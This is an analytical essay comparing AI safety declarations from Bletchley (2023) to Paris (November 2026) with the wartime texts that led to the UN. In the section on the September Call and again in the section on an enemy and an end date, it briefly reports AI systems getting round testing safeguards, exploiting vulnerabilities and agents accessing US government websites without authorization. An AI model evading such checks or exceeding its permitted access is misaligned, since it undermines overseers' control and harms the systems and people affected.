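Britain invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of frontier AI. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. The United States and China took part, but Russia did not. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists "countries represented" rather than signatories. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

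The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI included general-purpose models and some specialized systems with dangerous capabilities. It warned that people might misuse the models deliberately, or that developers might fail to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intent. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

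That sentence was probably the declaration's main achievement, because the United States and China had both accepted it. Britain's own *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a "landmark agreement".

The governments promised much less than their description of the risks might suggest. Their strongest verb was "resolve", which they used four times. They resolved to work together for safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of scientific research and to sustain a global dialogue. Each time they named "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" as the place for this work or as partners in it. Elsewhere they affirmed, welcomed, recognised, noted and encouraged. They did not "commit" or "pledge" anything. They also qualified their intentions with "as appropriate" or "where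 appropriate" five times, including when they said they would "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks.

Governments also kept their freedom to regulate differently, agreeing to build "respective risk-based policies" that might vary with national circumstances and law. They gave the developers of frontier models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not define an unacceptable level of risk or specify what anyone should do about a model that reached it.

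The Bletchley Declaration does not promise a new body. Its most definite statement about the future is that the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

Two of the most concrete results of the summit were British decisions. According to a minister's statement published by UK Parliament, Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models and do research. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Both fitted the declaration's aim of building a shared understanding of the risks, but Britain could have set up its institute without other countries agreeing to a declaration.

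### Seoul and the companies' promises

At the next summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a short declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from a larger group promised to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. China attended but did not join the ministers' statement.

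The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the summit, were more specific than anything governments had promised. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and during development where appropriate
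- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France

These promises were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds. But they had a deadline and a visible product, so outsiders could check at least part of them.

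The published frameworks suggest partial compliance. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. All twelve were among the 20 companies that had accepted those commitments, so three fifths had produced the kind of document they promised. This figure overstates compliance if some companies do not follow their published policies, and it may understate compliance because a few of the 20 were not building frontier models.

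It is harder to establish whether companies followed their frameworks. The best-known dispute concerns Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, partly because it had been slow to disclose whether outside bodies had tested the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments give no one the authority to settle such a dispute. They also let companies withhold information if disclosing it would increase risks or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the public benefit, which makes a breach difficult to prove.

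According to TVC News, governments and AI companies agreed in Seoul that the 2025 Paris summit would define "red-lines" for AI, meaning risk thresholds that would require international action. The Paris summit did not define any.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

France called its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the think tank CSIS, treats the new name as a sign of the most significant shift in the series, from an exclusive focus on safety to an interest in adopting the technology.

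The Paris summit's closing statement called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Its signatories included China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) puts the number of signatory countries at 58, while Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* gives "around a hundred", which may count attendees. The signatories also asked for a "global dialogue" on governance and warned against a few companies dominating the market. The aims were reasonable, but they gave governments almost nothing to do about the frontier risks they had described at Bletchley.

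The United States and Britain refused to sign. Reuters (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill) reported that the Americans did not immediately give a reason, though Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest. TVC News reported that Downing Street also said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security.

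RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that Britain's refusal could be read as a willingness to defend Bletchley's legacy. Britain's complaint about the lack of substance and its continued spending on its own institute support this reading. But a government that wanted to stay close to Washington would also have had good reason to give that explanation. Whatever its motive, Britain did not publish an alternative text that included the thresholds the French one lacked.

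The commentary also notes that researchers at events around the summit reported progress on measuring and managing AI risks, while political interest declined in the main hall. Anthropic, which had accepted the Seoul commitments, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit produced the declaration with the most supporters. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organizations had backed it. The total soon rose to 91, the figure given in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* on Vikaspedia, an Indian government-backed portal. A full list dated 24 February, reprinted in Chinese in 天天值得买's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), names 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

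The list of endorsers includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Israel and Iran. Every Bletchley country except Nigeria and Türkiye is also on it. The content of the text helps explain why governments that disagree on much else endorsed it.

The declaration has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, safe and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems. Under nearly every theme, the participants take note of a new charter, platform or handbook and call it voluntary, nonbinding or both. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, is a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that countries can adapt to their own needs. The participants also stress respect for national sovereignty.

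In the short paragraph on safety, the participants consider it important to understand potential security problems better, and they recognise the value of technical solutions, suitable policies and voluntary measures led by industry. The text does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or the companies' thresholds.

Fortune (2026) judged the week big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". That is fair, although binding commitments were probably never on offer. Many of the countries present worried less about frontier risk than about a few American and Chinese companies keeping most of AI's benefits, and the New Delhi declaration addressed that concern. Its platforms could help if governments fund and use them.

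### The Call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, just before the leaders' week of the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a one-page appeal on the risks of frontier AI. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by then, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

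The leaders were reacting to events as well as forecasts. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
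2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The leaders said the possible institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". No earlier text in the series had mentioned a new intergovernmental institution.

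It is still a request to explore. The leaders did not define the thresholds, propose a conference to draft a treaty or say who would pay. Their first request is also a little confused, because companies cannot make testing mandatory for one another. Only legislators can, and the leaders did not promise to introduce the necessary laws.

The Call's main weakness was that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when it appeared. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) said that the absence of the United States and China left global rules for frontier AI in doubt. Britain had its own plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed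 out that France had not signed. France was to host its own meeting on the subject in November.

### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration.

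Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and states that the declaration is open to further endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list, and the Dutch page gives no reason.

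The wording differs too. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants want quick results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. Canada published its text about an hour before the French presidency published its own, so Canada may have used an earlier draft.

Only five of the nine countries had taken part in the Bletchley Declaration, and only five had signed the September Call when it appeared. Germany, Australia and Singapore belonged to both earlier groups but are not on the Dutch list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

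This small group used stronger verbs than the governments at Bletchley. The signatories "commit today" to a framework for cooperation with three parts.

The first part is a common approach to evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

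The second part concerns responsibility. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Bletchley and New Delhi had nothing comparable. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". On open models, they acknowledged the danger of people stripping out safeguards but promised no particular measure.

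The third part deals with warnings. Governments and companies committed to sharing information about serious incidents, and policy makers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

That last clause is the closest the declaration comes to proposing an institution, and it is weaker than the one in the September Call. Leaders in September wanted to explore creating an institution for standards, verification and crisis meetings, while the November signatories, in a paragraph about reporting incidents, wanted to explore whether they needed a mechanism at all. Five countries signed both texts, so the weaker wording does not necessarily mean they had changed their minds. France, Britain and Japan had not joined the September group, and companies helped decide what was acceptable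 in November.

The November declaration is almost certainly nonbinding, since it has no clause on ratification or entry into force and companies signed it alongside governments. Three days later, two of its signatories issued a joint text that is explicitly nonbinding. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers agreed to explore closer work between their national AI bodies on testing and security, and specified that the statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

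### Six texts compared

| Text | Signatories or endorsers | Major absentees | Main promises or requests | Future institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; later New Zealand | Russia | study frontier risks together, support research, meet again | none |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Alibaba, DeepSeek | publish safety frameworks, set thresholds, hold back models that exceed them | none |
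| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries on an early count | United States, Britain | open, inclusive and ethical AI; less market concentration | only a "global dialogue" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | no leading AI power | wider access, skills, voluntary safety measures | none; several voluntary platforms |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | mandatory testing, common standards, shared incident reports | explore an institution for standards, verification and convening states |
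| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

The text with the most endorsers commits them to the least on safety, and the most detailed promises come from small groups. Six texts with different hosts and guest lists cannot establish a rule, but only two of the five government texts have both the United States and China as endorsers, and neither of those two contains a clause on a new institution.

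### Which earlier texts the November declaration cites

The Paris signatories named five efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation":

- the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries wrote principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023
- the companies' Seoul commitments
- a G7 meeting on AI at Evian
- the UN Security Council's meeting on AI of 23 September 2026
- the September Call

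The list omits Bletchley, where the series began. This is unlikely to be a slight to Britain, which signed the declaration, because France also left out its own summit statement of February 2025. New Delhi is missing too. The word "including" introduces the list, so it was not meant to be complete. The selection may reflect a preference for texts with instructions for developers over general statements by governments, but the two meetings on the list do not fit that explanation well.

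The omission matters because these texts are not formally linked. The November signatories did not adopt or reaffirm the Bletchley principles, and a country could sign one declaration without having joined the one before. By comparison, the signatories of the 1942 Declaration by United Nations expressly subscribed to the Atlantic Charter.

### The argument over shared risk limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, criticised the Paris Declaration as too weak. Its complaints included the absence of shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc. The declaration would let evaluators publish comparable results, but it does not specify which results should stop a company from training or releasing a model.

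The text supports this criticism. Its signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a country with lenient standards would have lenient obligations. Developers must be able to shut a model down, but the declaration does not specify when they must do so. In Seoul, two and a half years earlier, ministers had committed to work on thresholds.

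Macron defended the meeting on different grounds. He said that AI was advancing quickly and posed "real risks to our collective security", and that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. This answers the charge that the meeting achieved nothing, but not CeSIA's narrower point, because governments could have done all three and still disagreed about when a model is too dangerous.

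A better defence is that measurement has to come first. Governments can hardly enforce a common limit if laboratories test for the same danger in different ways and can't compare their results. The promised framework and repository could make those results comparable. But this defence holds only if someone later uses the measurements to set limits, and the declaration contains no date or procedure for doing so.

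The next opportunity may be the G20. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reported after the Paris meeting that the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the group in 2027 (*Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026)). The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement on limits.

### Results of the summit series

The summits have continued, which was not certain in 2023. Four took place in 27 months, and Switzerland has offered to host the next in 2027. Each time a host broadened the subject, the summits attracted more countries but moved somewhat away from their original purpose. The two texts of autumn 2026 came from separate initiatives, which suggests that governments worried about frontier AI no longer relied on the main series to deal with it.

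The scientific report is the clearest product of Bletchley. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full report, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. It gives governments with different policies a common account of the facts, as the Bletchley text proposed, but accepting the findings does not oblige a government to act.

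The network of institutes took longer to form. Britain and the United States created their institutes first, and ten countries and the EU then agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. Members have run joint exercises to find out why the same model gives different results in different countries' tests.

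The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Dutch government abbreviates as NAAIMES. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflect a change in political preferences more than in the testing, much of which continued.

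The Paris signatories recognised a role for the network in making evaluations more comparable and accessible. They did not give it the power to demand a model from a company or to block a release. The network has no founding treaty, and each institute has only the authority its own government gives it. Still, of everything the declarations have promised or produced, the network is the most like a working institution, because its members have staff, budgets and a technical task.

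### Institutions from outside the summits

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization separate from the EU, produced a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It requires parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

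The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it still did not have them a year after the signing ceremony. Its obligations are also general. Governments can choose how to address risks from private companies, and they do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. It sets no capability limits for frontier models. Negotiations began in 2022, so Bletchley cannot have prompted the convention.

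In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies that member states had planned in the Global Digital Compact the year before. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who are to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting for governments and other participants, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

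These bodies needed no new treaty because the UN already had the authority to create them. For the same reason, they cannot bind anyone. The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but the panel's members are accountable through a process in which every UN member has a vote. The panel can cover only non-military AI. The American vote against the appointments did not stop the panel from starting, but it may limit how much attention the US government pays to the results.

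China took a more traditional route, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

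China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. The organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and governance, keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair, and spread the benefits to all humanity. The report describes no power to inspect models or limit their capabilities. Founding agreements like this usually need ratification before they take effect, so the July ceremony was probably not the last step.

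The Shanghai agreement shows that governments can go from a proposal to a signed founding text in a year when one powerful sponsor wants it and invites mostly sympathetic partners. The agreement does not bring the two leading AI powers together. A week after the signing, participants in an international AI dialogue received a background briefing from Brookings titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

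## How far does the comparison with 1941 and 1942 hold?

The AI declarations resemble the Atlantic Charter and the Declaration by United Nations in wording, but they lack most of the conditions that helped the wartime allies build an organization. Of the nine features in the table, three are at least partly parallel, five differ and one is undecided. Nobody seems to have published a study applying the two wartime declarations to AI, so these judgments are based on the texts and on what governments did with them.

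| Feature | 1941–1945 | AI, 2023–2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording that rivals could accept | "existing obligations" let Britain keep its trade preferences | national approaches "may differ" | Parallel |
| Small first group, then open adherence | 2 governments, then 26, then 47 | Bletchley gained one country; the September Call is growing | Parallel for the Call only |
| Later texts cite earlier ones | the 1942 Declaration, the Moscow Declaration and the UN Charter each cite a predecessor | the 2026 Paris text credits Seoul and the Call, but not Bletchley | Weak parallel |
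| Universal language that outsiders can use | colonial politicians claimed the right of "all peoples" | benefits "for all", with little sign of use so far | Undecided |
| Signatures of the necessary powers | the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China signed in 1942 | the United States and China have jointly endorsed only texts that propose no institution | Difference |
| Aid or a seat for signatories | a seat in 1945; aid only indirectly | neither | Difference |
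| Binding pledges alongside the principles | two war pledges, probably binding | none | Difference |
| Common enemy and a foreseeable end | the Axis, until its defeat | neither | Difference |
| Control of what needs governing | governments directed armies and munitions | companies hold the most capable models | Difference |

The features are not equally important. Three of the four possible parallels concern drafting, which requires little of a government, while the differences mostly concern a government's reasons for accepting an institution.

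### Wording that rivals could accept

The wartime negotiators and the AI negotiators both used short qualifying phrases to avoid settling disagreements. The Charter's phrase "existing obligations" protected British trade preferences. In 1942 each government pledged its resources only against enemies "with which such government is at war", so the Soviet Union could sign and remain at peace with Japan. In the Bletchley text published by the UK government, countries agreed to build policies for reducing risk while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances".

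Meyer (2023) wrote in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* that the declaration lacked firm commitments because it was the first of its kind and a compromise between rivals with conflicting aims and legal systems. Agreeing on it did not require much trust. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, talked up China's attendance but said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions meant for like-minded countries.

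In the 1940s, Britain and the United States soon began negotiating over one of the ambiguities. Six months after the Charter, Britain committed to discussing trade discrimination because it needed American supplies. No comparable need has yet made the United States and China define how far their approaches to AI may differ.

### Who joined later, and what they joined

The governments at Bletchley resolved to "broaden" their cooperation with further countries, but their declaration has no procedure for joining. The September Call is a closer match for the 1942 Declaration, because the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland is open to endorsement by leaders of other countries. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries, most of them European, had signed by 13 October. If so, the Call gained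 more than ten countries in about three weeks, while the 1942 Declaration took five months to gain its first additional country.

The comparison makes the Call look weightier than it is, because signing it demands much less than joining the Declaration did. A government that adhered to the Declaration pledged its full resources to a war, and only countries giving material help could join. A leader who endorses the Call asks companies, governments and UN members to act, but makes no specific promise.

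The wartime texts also had steadier support than the AI declarations. All nine governments that adopted the London resolution of September 1941 signed the Declaration fourteen weeks later, whereas only ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley were among the 20 on the Call's first list. The sponsors of the San Francisco conference invited the Declaration's signatories, but no comparable group of governments has emerged for a future AI conference to invite.

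Citations of earlier AI texts are a weak parallel for a similar reason. Governments that subscribed to the Atlantic Charter in 1942 accepted its principles, and Article 3 of the UN Charter gave signatories of the Declaration a route to original membership. The AI texts credit earlier ones without attaching such consequences. In the declaration published by the Dutch government, the Paris signatories say that efforts including the Seoul commitments and the Call "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. The Call welcomes "recently launched initiatives" without naming any. The link was closer at Seoul in 2024, where leaders annexed a separate statement of intent on AI safety science to their declaration, which the UK government published. That statement concerned technical cooperation, and the countries involved went on to form the network of institutes.

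### Language that outsiders could use

The Charter's third point was useful to Burmese and Nigerian politicians because it recognised a specific right, held by all peoples, to choose their form of government. The Bletchley Declaration also uses universal language, including the statement that AI should be safe "for the good of all", but it identifies nobody who may demand anything. A critic can accuse a government of neglecting that aim, but it is harder to show that the government has denied someone a right.

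The Call may be easier to use, because its signatories state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A critic could quote that against a company whose systems had escaped its control, or against a government that let the company continue.

The best example so far of outsiders using an AI text is the British parliamentarians' accusation that Google broke its Seoul commitments. They relied on a company's specific promise, not on a universal principle. Governments in poorer countries have an obvious reason to invoke the broader principles. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the governments of the Global South as bystanders while American companies and their government decide how to supervise AI. The Nigerian newspaper *West African Pilot* telegraphed Churchill about the Atlantic Charter within three months of its publication. A similar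 appeal to the Bletchley Declaration is hard to name after three years, but one could still come.

### The missing powers

The four governments at the head of the 1942 list later became four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. They could not have made a security organization work without one another. The United States and China have a similar position in frontier AI, and neither was on the Call's first list. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2026) sees the two countries heading towards confrontation on AI instead of cooperation.

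The Call's membership resembles that of the Declaration of St James's Palace of June 1941 more than that of the Atlantic Charter. The St James's Palace declaration included neither the United States nor the Soviet Union, but both had joined a common pledge within seven months, so an early text can matter even if the strongest countries are absent. However, both powers entered the war because they were attacked, not because the smaller allies persuaded them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union ten days after the St James's Palace meeting, and Japan attacked the United States that December.

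Roosevelt first planned for an Anglo-American police force to keep the peace, but this plan later gave way to a universal organization. Executives of American AI companies have proposed something closer to his first plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. All three plans included independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they differed on the US government's role. A US-led AI body might also widen to include other countries, although China would have little reason to join one on American terms.

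### What a signature was worth

Signing the wartime declarations brought less material help than one might assume. Roosevelt's press release of August 1941 covered both supplies and the eight principles, but Congress had already authorized the aid. Only the lend-lease agreements of 1942 formally connected the aid to the principles.

A seat at the founding conference was a stronger incentive, but it came late. The 26 governments that first signed the Declaration could not have known that signing would help qualify them for that conference three years later. Signing an AI declaration brings no comparable reward today, but that alone does not rule one out later.

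The Call's second request is for countries "across all regions" to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This would benefit countries that had not endorsed the Call as much as those that had, so it gives no country a reason to sign. Komaitis wants institutions to earn accreditation by proving that they can handle frontier systems securely, with controlled access to models as a possible next step. He does not present this as an incentive, but it could work better as one, because a government that could not otherwise examine the most advanced models might accept common rules to get that access. But developers control the access, so governments could offer it only with the developers' agreement or by passing laws.

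The wartime signatories also accepted some limits on their freedom. In the text printed in the Statutes at Large, each government "pledges itself" to use its full resources and to make no separate peace. These pledges did not oblige anyone to join a postwar organization, so the lack of similar pledges in the AI texts does not rule out a future AI organization. But signing did show that a government was willing to be constrained. Endorsing Bletchley or the Call reveals much less about what a government would accept in a treaty.

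On 29 September 2026 executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a different kind of pledge at the White House, a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen objects that company boards would be in charge of auditing their own firms, and that no regulator would see the results or be able to punish a breach. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. A purely moral obligation gives another government no legal claim, even if it is called "binding".

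### An enemy and an end date

The wartime allies could plan for a definite event, the defeat of their enemies. The Charter's sixth point describes the peace that should follow "the final destruction of the Nazi tyranny", and the planners of 1943 and 1944 knew that victory would leave them with occupied territory, refugees and defeated armies. The allies did not all have the same enemies, since the Soviet Union was at peace with Japan, but no signatory of the 1942 Declaration was itself a source of the danger it described.

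The signatories of the AI declarations have no common enemy like the Axis. They include governments and companies that are building or financing the systems that worry them. Rival governments may all fear losing control of AI but fear each other's use of it more. The problem also has no obvious end. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two because capabilities change so quickly. An AI institution would therefore have to begin work during the emergency. In 1943 Pasvolsky designed a provisional council that would have begun work during the war, but governments never adopted his plan.

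A disaster might take the place of a common enemy. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when governments can no longer ignore the consequences of inaction. The events of 2026 partly test this idea. Görgen reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier in the year. That month, the American government backed a voluntary commitment, while other leaders asked UN members to explore an institution.

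These incidents produced more declarations, but no binding agreement. Someone who accepts the Chatham House argument could reply that the incidents were too small. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because people can call any crisis too small after it fails to produce an agreement. It would also be alarming if an agreement required a crisis as large as the Second World War.

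### Companies among the signatories

Only governments signed the 1942 Declaration. Private firms made many of the weapons, but governments bought them and decided where to send them, so their promise to commit their resources was credible. In AI, according to Komaitis, a few companies control much of the computing power, capital, expertise and access to the most advanced systems. He worries that governments will depend on these companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

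This explains why companies now sign declarations themselves. The latest example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organizes conferences on relations with the United States, drafted them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations took two months and that the companies that accepted the principles include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google had stayed out of the Paris Declaration a month earlier.

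Some developers want limits that go further. Fauchet describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed the idea. Fauchet supports it but doubts that companies can keep such a voluntary promise on their own, because a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them.

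Private control of AI is a difference from 1942, but it matters partly because the United States is absent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are American companies, and Congress could require them to accept inspections. An institution backed by American and Chinese law would need the companies' consent much less. Without that backing, the companies' signatures matter more, and companies can withdraw support they gave voluntarily.

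### Three clauses about a future body

The Charter, Bletchley and the Call deal with the prospect of a new body in quite different ways.

| Text | Wording | Who would create it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Charter, eighth point | "pending the establishment of a wider and permanent system of general security" | unstated | provide general security |
| Bletchley Declaration | "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" | nobody; no new body proposed | not applicable |
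| September Call, third request | "explore creating an international institution" | UN member states | set standards, enable verification, convene states |

Roosevelt and Churchill assumed that a permanent system would exist but left its form open. The Call is much clearer about the form but treats its existence as less certain. It uses the word "institution", which goes further than the "system" Roosevelt accepted in 1941, and gives that institution three tasks. But UN members could explore the idea, decide against it and still have fulfilled the Call's request.

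The Bletchley Declaration allowed for new arrangements but did not propose an organization. In it, governments resolved to support a scientific network that would complement "existing and new" forms of collaboration. The network of testing institutes fits that description. Bletchley's aim is more modest than the Charter's, but governments have already achieved part of it.

The Moscow Declaration of 1943 shows more clearly what the Call lacks. In it, four powers recognized that a general international organization was necessary, wanted it at the earliest practicable date and said which states could belong. The Call includes the idea of an institution but none of these three points. The Paris signatories were even more tentative, agreeing only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help".

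### Counting the months

Roosevelt and Churchill published the Atlantic Charter on 14 August 1941, and governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, a little over 46 months later. The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023, and the same interval from that date ends on 13 September 2027.

In early December 2026, the Bletchley Declaration is 37 months old. The Atlantic Charter was that old in mid-September 1944, when American, British and Soviet officials were at Dumbarton Oaks drafting proposals for the UN. Chinese officials took part from the end of the month, after the Soviet delegation had finished. The four governments had agreed eleven months earlier that such an organization should exist. No comparable group of governments is now drafting an agreement to govern frontier AI, so by this measure AI diplomacy is well behind.

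The calendar depends on which events one chooses to compare:

- From the Atlantic Charter to the UN Charter's entry into force took 50 months. The same interval from Bletchley ends in January 2028.
- From the Moscow Declaration to the signing of the UN Charter took 20 months. If the Call is the AI counterpart of the Moscow text, the equivalent date is May 2028.
- The interval between the UN's space principles and the General Assembly's approval of the space treaty was three years. Counted from Bletchley, it ended in November 2026.
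- The human rights covenants took 18 years, which would allow until 2041.

Even if everyone agreed on the starting point, the passage of time alone would not create an institution. In the 1940s, the war determined how quickly planners had to act. By mid-September 1944 Allied troops had reached the German border, and the planners had good reason to expect that they would soon need postwar arrangements. A longer war might have delayed the organization, and a defeat would have prevented it. No comparable event has created a deadline for building an institution after the Bletchley Declaration.

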